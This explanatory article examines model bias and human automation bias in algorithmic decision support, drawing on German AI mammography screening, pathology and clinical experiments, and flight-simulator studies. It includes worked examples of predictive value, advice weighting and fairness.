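# Bias in algorithmic decision support in medicine, traffic and airline operations

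## What is algorithmic decision support, and what does bias mean in it?

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a person a score, alert, ranking, recommendation or draft while the person keeps the formal decision. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it. Radiologists use such software to read X-rays, traffic police to decide which drivers to stop or fine, flight dispatchers to plan routes, and pilots and air traffic controllers to watch for hazards. Older systems apply rules that engineers wrote. Many newer ones contain a machine-learned model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past records.

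"Bias" has two senses in this setting. Model bias is systematic error in the software's output that affects some groups, places or conditions more than others. Automation bias is the operator's tendency to rely on that output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. Following one decision from start to finish shows where each can enter.

### From the X-ray to the recorded outcome

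Germany's breast screening programme is for women aged 50 to 69. Radiographers take four X-ray images of each participant, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds the images suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at twelve sites could read any examination with or without Vara MG, a program from the Berlin company Vara. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women through this process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). At least one author was affiliated with Vara.

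The program's models learned from more than 2 million images. Models of this type need labels, which record the right answer for each example. Attaching labels is called annotation. Radiologists outlined findings on more than 200,000 images. The labels "normal", "benign" and "malignant" came from reports, annotations and biopsies, and a woman's later screenings were used to confirm "normal".

Such labels can only be as good as the procedure behind them. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Vara-funded study of the company's system, used only cancers that screening had detected and left out those that it missed and that came to light between rounds. "Cancer that radiologists found" was therefore a proxy label for cancer, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of the one we want to predict. If radiologists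 habitually overlook some kind of tumour, a model trained on such labels will see few examples of it and is unlikely to learn to find it.

The software gives each new examination a score between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious). It hides the score from the radiologist and uses two thresholds, which the developers calibrated on older German screening data, to label examinations. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, labels roughly the least suspicious 60% of examinations "normal". A second, tuned to raise few false alarms, labels about 1.5% highly suspicious. The rest get no label. The developers decided which mistakes to tolerate when they set the thresholds, before any radiologist opened a file.

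The radiologist sees the "normal" tag in the worklist before looking at the images. The alert appears only after the radiologist has judged an examination clear that the program rated highly suspicious. It marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. This step is human review, in which a person checks an individual machine output before it takes effect. Among the 260,739 women in the group read with the program, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the program had tagged as normal.

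What the programme then records depends on what the radiologists decided. A recalled woman has further tests and perhaps a biopsy, so her file shows whether she had cancer. A woman whose alert the radiologist rejected usually goes home without further tests, and nobody yet knows whether the rejection was right. Eisemann and colleagues expect that finding out will take two to three years of follow-up. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are recorded only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. A later model trained on such files learns partly from decisions that an earlier model influenced. This did not happen during the study, because Vara updated its models three times without using the study's data.

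### What the operator receives

A bare score leaves the most to the operator, who must decide both what score is too high and what to do about it. A ranking also leaves every case for the operator to decide, though those at the bottom may get very little time. With an alert, someone else has already set the threshold, but the operator must check whether the alert is right and keep checking cases that have no alert. A recommendation names an action, such as recalling a patient or taking a more northerly route. A default takes effect unless the operator intervenes, so it requires the least work. Draft text, such as a radiology report awaiting a signature, requires the reader to catch errors and notice omissions, even though it seems to require little work.

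These differences affect how much people rely on the aid. Citing an earlier review, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the operator's analysis.

One product can combine several forms of decision support, and operators may use them in unplanned ways. Vara MG offered a filtered list that presented the "normal" examinations one after another for quick reading. Some radiologists worked through that list and then switched to their usual software for everything else. As a result, there were more cancers among the examinations read without the program, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their statistical analysis. Within the program, the median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for one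 with no mark. Some of that gap must be due to easier images, but it is impossible to tell from the times alone how much is due to the tag itself.

A 2016 US statute removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's current guidance on the subject is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

### Counting right and wrong outputs

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that a model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Leibig and colleagues ran their model alone, with a single threshold, on images from two sites whose data it had not been trained on. Its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%. The average single radiologist did somewhat better on the same images, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%.

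Neither number tells an operator how far to believe an alert. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is really present. In the German study it was 6.2 detected cancers per 1,000 women. Applied to 100,000 women, the model's error rates and that base rate give these counts:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the examination | 525 | 8,646 | 9,171 |
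| Model does not flag it | 95 | 90,734 | 90,829 |
| Total | 620 | 99,380 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 525 out of 9,171, or 5.7%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

So a model that classifies 91% of examinations correctly would still be wrong in about 94 of every 100 alerts, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. If the same model were used in a clinic where 62 women in 1,000 have cancer, its positive predictive value would rise to 39%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. An operator who learned in one place how much to trust an alert would trust alerts too much or too little in the other.

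In the lower row, only one in about 950 unflagged examinations contains a cancer, so a radiologist who rechecked them all would nearly always find that the machine's result was correct.

The table is an illustration, and it slightly overstates the model's sensitivity because it counts only cancers that screening caught. The actual programme used a much stricter threshold for alerts and showed them only for examinations that a radiologist had just cleared. About 9% of the alerts shown ended in a cancer diagnosis.

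### Two biases that can occur separately

A model can be inaccurate without being biased. If the 95 missed cancers in the table are spread evenly across all women, the model is no less accurate for one group than for another. But if 500 of the 620 cancers occur in one group of women and 120 in another, and the model finds 450 of the first and 75 of the second, it catches 90% of cancers in one group and 62.5% in the other. The total found is still 525, so the overall sensitivity is the same and only a breakdown by group would reveal the difference. Leibig and colleagues checked sensitivity by breast density, lesion size, screening site and manufacturer of the X-ray machine. Their checks did not cover the less common makes of machine, which produced 12.3% of the images, because the researchers used those images for training and excluded them from the tests.

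Automation bias can occur without any such defect in the model. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flying task in which half of 80 students had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid was fairly reliable, staying silent for only 6 of the 100 events, and the experimenters had spread those six evenly over the types of event. Its users were still less watchful, missing 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid. But the students with the aid got more of the 100 events right overall (88.67 against 83.68), so automation bias can exist in a system that does more good than harm.

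In the reverse case, the model is biased but the operator keeps checking its output. German radiologists caught 20 cancers that the program had tagged "normal", although some of them never saw the tag, since only one of the two readers had to be using the program. If such errors had clustered in one group of women, the model would have been biased but the decisions would not.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available to the operator. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. By the same reasoning, they exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. This definition seems right, and it means that a biased output can pass straight into the decision through no fault of the operator when the operator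 has no independent evidence or no time to look at it.

### The errors that operators make

People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The students in Skitka's experiment made both kinds of error. The aid gave them six wrong instructions, and they followed an average of 3.92, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges on the same screen were always accurate.

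Complacency, which is related to automation bias, is the habit of monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Definitions of the two terms vary. The aviation researchers who made "automation bias" a standard term used it for both omission and commission errors. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, connects automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as close to complacency.

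Anchoring is the influence of a first value or suggestion on a later judgement, even when the operator does not simply accept it. Vara's alert cannot anchor the first reading because it appears afterwards, which Eisemann and colleagues present as a way to limit automation bias. The "normal" tag, however, appears before the reading. They acknowledge that it may exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same effect would also make radiologists less likely to recall a woman with cancer who was wrongly tagged "normal".

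Showing the machine's advice second also risks negative consultation, in which the operator changes a correct initial judgement to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Of the 541 recalls that followed accepted alerts, 337 did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. In most of these, a radiologist had presumably been right the first time, but the other 204 recalls did lead to a cancer diagnosis.

Those 204 also show the harm the opposite fault can cause. Human-factors researchers call it disuse when people neglect automation that would have served them better than their own methods. Algorithm aversion, a more recent term, is the tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. An override is a decision to act against the machine's output, and it may be wise or foolish. German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody can tell which were sound overrides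 and which were missed cancers until the follow-up is complete.

### Where the ideas came from, and what machine learning changed

The worry is older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control. She observed that designers who distrust the operator automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. The operator must then watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. But people cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour, and the skills needed for a takeover decay without practice. She also argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor has no adequate standard for rejecting the computer's decisions, and so has an "impossible task".

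In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the problem in the cockpit, in research with NASA. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the term by the errors that arise when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which in this account the operator uses to save effort. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought complacency and automation bias, until then largely separate topics, into one theory based on attention. They found that complacency appears when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They also gave a larger role to overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's reliability warrants.

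Neither explanation fully fits the evidence. The students in Skitka's study estimated that their aid was about 81% reliable when it was really 94% reliable, yet they still relied on it. That is hard to reconcile with overtrust, although they gave their estimates at the end, when they could easily recall the aid's failures. Divided attention cannot be the full explanation either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart tracing.

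Most of this early work concerned machines with explicit rules. Bainbridge wrote of decisions that can be "fully specified", and an engineer could in principle read such a specification and find the fault. Skitka's simulation included an accurate gauge beside the aid. A learned model has no comparable list of rules to read. Its developers choose the data, the labels and the training method, and the computer finds patterns in the images that are associated with cancer. Some of those patterns may be accidents of the training data, such as traces of a particular clinic's equipment. Relying on such patterns is known as shortcut learning, and Leibig and colleagues tested their model at two unfamiliar sites to check for it.

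These errors are statistical. Developers can estimate how often a model will be wrong on cases like those in the test data, but they usually cannot say in advance which cases those will be, and the rate may shift with a new population or a new machine. The model may also change. Vara's software was updated ten times during the German study. A radiologist also has no accurate gauge beside the screen to check the model against, and must wait for a biopsy, if someone orders one, or for the next screening round two years later. The older experiments' findings about human attention may well apply here, but their findings about how easily an operator can catch the machine's mistake are a weaker guide.

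## How does a machine's output change what an operator does?

A machine's output changes how much of the other evidence, such as images, gauges or the road, an operator looks at and how much weight they give it. The operator can still use that evidence to reach a different conclusion. The output's effect is hard to isolate. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. The most common measure in those studies was how often people agreed with a machine's wrong recommendation. That measure doesn't distinguish between people who never looked at the evidence, people who looked and changed their minds, and people who would have made the same mistake alone.

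### Seeing the advice first

Operators who see a machine's advice before forming their own view tend to look for evidence that supports it, a form of confirmation bias. According to a review by Romeo and Conti, Gaube and colleagues saw this in doctors who had advice at hand when they diagnosed chest X-rays. The review also describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which participants judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the machine's suggestion before making up their minds were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

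Asking operators to judge before they see the machine's answer seems to change which mistakes they make more than whether they make them. Cabitza and colleagues compared both orders with radiologists and cardiologists. Doctors who saw the machine's answer first became more accurate overall, but wrong answers also influenced them more. Doctors who judged first tended to stick to their own reading if the machine disagreed, and to trust it too much later if it had agreed.

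An output can also narrow the area an operator searches. Radiologists in a mammography study saw heat maps laid over the images, and they apparently concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

### How far the estimate moves

When the output is a number, researchers can measure how strongly it pulls on the operator's judgement. The usual model treats the final judgement as a weighted average:

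final judgement = w × advice + (1 − w) × own estimate.

The weight w is 0 if the operator ignores the advice and 1 if the operator adopts it fully. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and the machine's estimate is 60%. With w = 0.3, the pathologist settles on 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. Researchers who know all three estimates can calculate w by dividing the change in the pathologist's estimate (9 percentage points) by the difference between the machine's estimate and the pathologist's first one (30 percentage points).

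Earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that people give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average. That may well be too little. If the adviser is as accurate as the person advised and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.5 gives the smallest expected error, and a more accurate adviser should get more. A high weight is therefore a bias only when the machine's accuracy on the case at hand does not justify it.

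By the same formula, a model's bias affects human decisions even if the operator never accepts an output in full. If a machine's estimates are 20 points too low for one group of patients, an operator with a w of 0.3 will give those patients estimates 6 points lower than they would without the machine.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight 28 pathology experts gave to a model's predictions. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then assessed the same images two weeks later with a trained model's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Some genetic tests fail if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. The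 model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

With the model's help, the experts' average distance from the true figure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in the 67 of 560 aided estimates where an expert crossed the 25% line to the model's side, the move introduced more errors (38) than it corrected (29). Those 38 negative consultations make up 7% of all aided estimates.

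An expert can cross the line without accepting the machine's figure. In the study's statistical model, the machine's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. If an expert correctly puts a sample at 30% and the machine's figure is 10%, these weights bring the expert down to about 21%, which is well above the machine's figure but on the wrong side of the line.

Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the machine's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Negative consultations were no more common (19 in each condition), but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. More experienced experts relied less on the machine. Reliance averaged about 0.5 on an index from 0 to 1 and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience.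 Rosbach and colleagues point out that this may also lead experienced people to neglect good advice.

Every expert in the experiment did the unaided round first, and no group repeated the task without the machine, which weakens both the 7% and the weights. Tumour cell percentages are notoriously hard to estimate by eye, so some experts would presumably have changed their answers on a second look anyway, and this may account for some of the 38 changes. The anchoring finding is somewhat better supported, because the estimates still moved towards the machine's prediction, though less strongly, when it was worse than the expert's own.

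### When checking costs more than accepting

Checking an output takes time and effort, while accepting it takes almost none. Roughly speaking, a check is worth making if

chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check.

By this reasoning, operators have less reason to check each output of a more reliable machine, so they scrutinize its remaining errors less. An operator who decides how much to check based on the machine's overall reliability will also check too little in any group where the machine is less reliable.

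Romeo and Conti conclude that people rely more on a machine when its output is hard to verify or their workload is high. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people used a machine's ratings to help them choose between job candidates, and those who examined the ratings more thoroughly made better choices. Participants checked less when the screen condensed everything into one matching score, although their decisions were no worse. Reminding them of their responsibility did not significantly increase checking.

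People also skip checks that seem to take very little effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported the flight simulation described above in *Does automation bias decision-making?* The students followed about 65% of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the same screen showed accurate gauges. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The joystick task may explain why. The students had to keep a moving target centred throughout each trial of more than eight minutes. This took most of their attention, so checking a gauge meant taking some attention off the target. But the students without an aid had the same joystick task and still managed to watch the gauges.

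### When silence seems to mean safety

An operator who receives a wrong instruction has something to check. When an alerting system misses a problem, the operator has to look for it unprompted, and most unprompted checks find nothing. In the flight simulation, students who used the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for the other students.

When the aid's prompts were correct, its users responded correctly to an average of 83.0 out of 88 events, against 71.9 for the students without it. The aided students had stopped doing part of the monitoring, but Skitka found no sign that this freed their attention for anything else. They were no better at the joystick task and found the experiment just as difficult.

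Later work on image recognition supports the same conclusion. In experiments by Matzen and colleagues, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people found it harder to notice a machine's missed targets than its false alarms.

It is rational for an operator to be reassured when the machine flags nothing. In the breast screening illustration above, an unflagged examination was about one-sixth as likely to contain a cancer as the average examination. The harm comes when the operator also looks less carefully, because the operator's check was supposed to catch what the machine missed.

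Alberdi (2009) argues that "over-reliance" can be a misleading name for an operator's failure to notice a problem that an alerting system has also missed. Several mechanisms can cause this error, some of which have little to do with the operator's attitude to the machine. For example, an operator may look straight at the relevant gauge and not take in the reading. Organisations that diagnose over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which in Alberdi's view do not address all the causes.

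### Too much trust, or too little effort?

If automation bias comes mainly from overtrust, giving operators accurate information about the machine's failures should help. This may not work if the bias comes mainly from mental shortcuts, because operators who are saving effort may know all about the failures and still not check the machine's output.

Some evidence supports trust as an explanation for reliance. In the flight simulation, students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). So did students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility, and that correlation was stronger (0.66). But the students answered these questions after the task, and people who have relied on an aid may well describe it more favourably. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust explained a substantial share of the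 variation in reliance, but at most 24%.

Other evidence fits the overtrust account poorly, because people relied on a machine without holding, on reflection, the belief that was supposed to explain their reliance. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The radiologists in Gaube's study rated advice lower when they thought it came from a machine, but still relied on it.

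Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding from Skitka's later work that may reconcile the two accounts. In experiments where participants already had all the information, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether they followed it against the evidence. When they had to seek the information out, attention and effort mattered much more than belief. So people who overrule evidence they have seen probably do so mainly because they trust the computer, while those who never look at the evidence are probably mainly saving effort.

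Skitka also suggests a social explanation, based on the finding that people work less hard in a group than alone. An operator may treat the machine as a colleague who shares the job and the responsibility. The correlation with offloading responsibility fits this idea. Another of Skitka's experiments may also fit it, since two-person crews made about as many errors with the aid as people working alone.

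### Who is more susceptible, and when

Romeo and Conti find that professional experience is the most consistent protection. However, that protection is incomplete. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in Mosier's 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible reason is that experience helps people recognise a bad recommendation but does not prompt them to look when there is no recommendation.

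Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with a machine's help. Those who knew least about AI tended to disregard the machine, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to relying on it when they should.

Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. In these studies, people with less time to decide fairly consistently made judgements closer to the machine's. High stakes do not seem to make people more careful. Explanations of the machine's output often increase trust without helping people spot its errors, though Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easily understood explanations can help with hard tasks.

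These patterns come from studies with very different tasks and measures, many of which tested a factor only once. Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations about incidents such as burglaries and stabbings. The results of all three suggest that people follow a machine when it agrees with what they already think. Romeo and Conti reply that this does not explain why some people follow advice they distrust. Both behaviours could occur, in different people or in the same person at different times.

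### What reliance does to a thousand cases

Whether an aid does more good than harm depends on how the operator's errors overlap with the machine's. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, an operator working alone gets 850 right, the machine gets 900 right, and both are wrong in 20. The operator alone would then be right in 80 of the 100 cases the machine gets wrong, and the machine would be right in 130 of the 150 cases the operator gets wrong.

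Now the operator sees the machine's output. In 40% of the 80 cases where only the operator was right, the operator switches to the machine's wrong answer, which makes 32 negative consultations. In 60% of the 130 cases where only the machine was right, the operator adopts its answer, which corrects 78 errors. The operator now gets 850 − 32 + 78 = 896 cases right, so accuracy rises from 85% to 89.6%, just below the machine's 90%.

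Suppose, however, that half of the machine's errors fall on one group of 100 cases, so that it is wrong in 50 of them, and that the operator behaves the same way towards everyone. Alone, the operator would get 40 of those 50 cases right, along with about 43 of the other 50. With the machine, the operator gets 16 of those 40 wrong and avoids only about 4 of the errors they would have made on the other 50.

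| Share of cases decided correctly | Group of 100 | Other 900 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50% | 94.4% | 90% |
| Operator alone | 82.8% | 85.2% | 85% |
| Operator with machine | 71.1% | 91.7% | 89.6% |

The operator considerably reduces the machine's bias, since the group the machine disfavors would fare far worse if it decided alone. But that group fares worse than it did before the operator used the machine, and the gap between it and everyone else has grown from about 2.5 points to 20.5.

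Overall accuracy would improve even if the operator followed the machine in 97% of the 80 cases where doing so would cause an error, because the 78 corrections would still outnumber those errors. In the group of 100, following it in 11% of such cases is enough to cancel the benefit.

The example also shows how much a reported rate of automation bias depends on the denominator. The 32 negative consultations are 3.2% of all cases, but 40% of the cases in which the operator was right at first and the machine was wrong. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all cases, so it understates how often experts changed a right answer to a wrong one in such cases.

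### Why a fairer prediction need not give fairer decisions

Correcting the model would help the group of 100, because the operator in that example has no bias of their own. But real operators may have mistaken beliefs about a group, and a model that treats everyone alike can leave those beliefs unchanged. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows this with a formal model. It measures unfairness by disparity, the difference between the decisions made about two people who differ only in their group.

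In the model, an operator estimates a quantity, such as a test score, for each person. The operator starts with beliefs about each group and then sees a machine's prediction, which is the average of past cases. One version of the machine averages all the groups together, and another averages each group separately.

Suppose people in group A score 52 on average and those in group B score 50, but the operator believes the averages are 60 and 50. The groups are the same size, so a machine that reports only the pooled average gives an estimate of 51 for everyone. If the machine decided alone, there would be no disparity. But an operator who sees 51 learns only that their beliefs, which average 55, were 4 points too high overall. They lower both estimates by 4 points, to 56 and 46, and the gap between the groups remains 10 points. Reporting separate averages of 52 and 50 would add a 2-point disparity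 to the machine's output but reduce the disparity in the operator's decisions, because it would correct the operator's belief about the gap. If those averages rest on plenty of data, the operator's estimates end up about 2 points apart.

With less data, the correction is only partial. The gap after seeing separate averages is

w × true gap + (1 − w) × believed gap, where w = nτ² ÷ (nτ² + 2σ²).

This is the same weighted average, where n is the number of past cases, σ² is how much individual results vary, and τ² is how unsure the operator is of their own beliefs. The operator gives the machine more weight when there are more cases, but an operator who is completely certain (τ² = 0) learns nothing from it. Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for operators who overestimate the gap but are open to evidence. With enough data, leaving out the group makes these operators' decisions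 less accurate and more unequal.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score for other test-takers. Women had done better on average, but participants guessed that they had done worse than men when the average score combined both genders. The difference in guesses disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women.

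That result only partly fits the model's prediction. When men and women had matching ages and education, participants given pooled averages rated them about equally, while those given separate averages showed a larger difference in women's favour. Apparently, participants had misjudged how age and education relate to maths scores for each gender, but had not rated women lower than similar men. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

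The model also assumes that the data are unbiased and that the operator weighs evidence rationally and wants to be accurate. It does not cover an operator who gives the same output more weight for one group than for another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found something like this when they asked people to decide which teachers' contracts to end. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a Dutch teacher had a similar score. Because the scores were already similar, making them fairer could not have removed that difference.

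## How often do clinicians follow wrong machine advice?

In experiments where a machine gave clinicians wrong advice, they answered wrongly in between half and about nine in ten cases. Some of them would have been wrong without the machine, so it misled them less often than these figures suggest. An experiment with 223 dermatologists separated errors caused by the advice from those the doctors would have made anyway. Doctors who had the right answer abandoned it after wrong advice about one time in seven.

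### The mammography benchmark

The usual point of comparison is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, while a simulated AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were right, but the experimenters had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better with wrong suggestions, at 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

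These results don't show how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice. The low percentages apply only to cases where the machine was wrong, and the experimenters made it wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. At that error rate, inexperienced radiologists would be right in 0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8% = 61.7% of cases overall. If the machine were wrong in only 5% of cases and they behaved the same way, they would be right in 76.7%.

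Radiologists might well behave differently with a machine that is rarely wrong, though, because they would have less reason to check it. They might therefore accept a larger share of its errors, but they would encounter far fewer of them.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones a real model makes. If a model fails mostly on images that radiologists also find hard, its wrong advice can spoil fewer correct readings, because radiologists would misread more of those images unaided. Radiologists should find the model's errors easier to catch if they fall on images that any radiologist would read correctly. Experimenters who want enough cancers to analyse often need a reading list with an unusually high share of them, but *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that such a list may shift the point at which a radiologist calls something suspicious.

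The 79.7% score is from readings with correct suggestions, which may have helped. The fall to 19.8% therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Separating the two would require a reading of the same images with no advice.

### Errors in diagnoses and drafts

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial in which doctors trained in AI diagnosed cases. They could choose whether to use ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (software that has learned from huge amounts of text and answers in prose). One group received recommendations with planted errors, and the other received error-free ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial.

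*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, states that the errors misled these doctors despite their training. This is a useful warning against relying on training alone. But the trial has the same limitation as the mammography experiment, since it compares bad advice with good advice. The difference between the groups therefore includes both doctors who were misled by bad advice and doctors who would have missed the diagnosis on their own but made it with correct advice.

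Biro and colleagues (2025) found that doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages approved drafts containing errors. A fluent draft gives the doctor no score or category to compare with their own. To notice that a reply leaves out a warning, the doctor must first work out what a good reply would contain, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) had the highest rate of planted errors. In this study, 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then immediately learned whether it was correct and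 gained or lost ten points.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, which led to some missing answers, and the researchers counted all 50 of these as rejections. Without them, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

Participants kept accepting much of the advice from a machine that was wrong more often than right, even though they received feedback after every case. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they made the right decision in 66% of cases, while rejecting all the advice would have been right in 52%. Before they saw the feedback, they also rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in correct ones, but their doubts often weren't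 strong enough to make them reject the advice.

It's hard to know how much of this is automation bias. Participants didn't diagnose the patients themselves first, so nobody can tell whether they abandoned a right answer or never had one. Most were nurses, and Choudhury and colleagues say they didn't intend the task to test independent diagnosis. A nurse who lacks the knowledge to judge a diagnosis has little evidence against it, so accepting it wouldn't count as automation bias under the stricter definition discussed earlier. The participants also came from a paid online panel, and no one independently verified their credentials.

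### When the model is wrong about a kind of patient

Those experiments planted errors in individual cases. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) instead tested the effect of a systematically biased model, which is closer to the concern about unfair decisions. According to HealthDay, clinicians read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the nine came without model output, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own.

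A standard model made the clinicians more accurate, and a systematically biased one made them less accurate. The study also measured their accuracy without a model, which the two comparisons of bad advice with good advice did not, so the drop can't simply be the absence of help. The biased model's errors affected the clinicians' judgements even though they were free to disagree with it.

Some of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. In principle, clinicians can discount the model's answer if they see that it relied on an irrelevant part of the image. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* as evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. One likely reason is that a marked region shows where the model found its evidence but not whether it interpreted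 that evidence correctly, so a biased model may well highlight the lungs just as a sound one would.

### A commercial product and live patients

Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, tested S-Detect, a program on Samsung ultrasound machines that labels lumps in the thyroid gland "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". They did not plant any errors in its advice. Eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine more experienced doctors each scanned the same five patients at a Copenhagen hospital. For each patient, each operator graded the lump, ran the program on an image they had chosen, and graded the lump again. The researchers used each grade and the lump's size to work out whether the operator was in effect recommending a biopsy.

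The program was right in 71% of cases on average, but it labelled the only cancer correctly 15% of the time. In the 90 cases that the researchers could analyse, operators changed their biopsy recommendation 11 times after seeing the program's answer. Seven of these changes were from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Students made seven of the 11 changes and the most experienced group made one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 69.8% to 69.3%.

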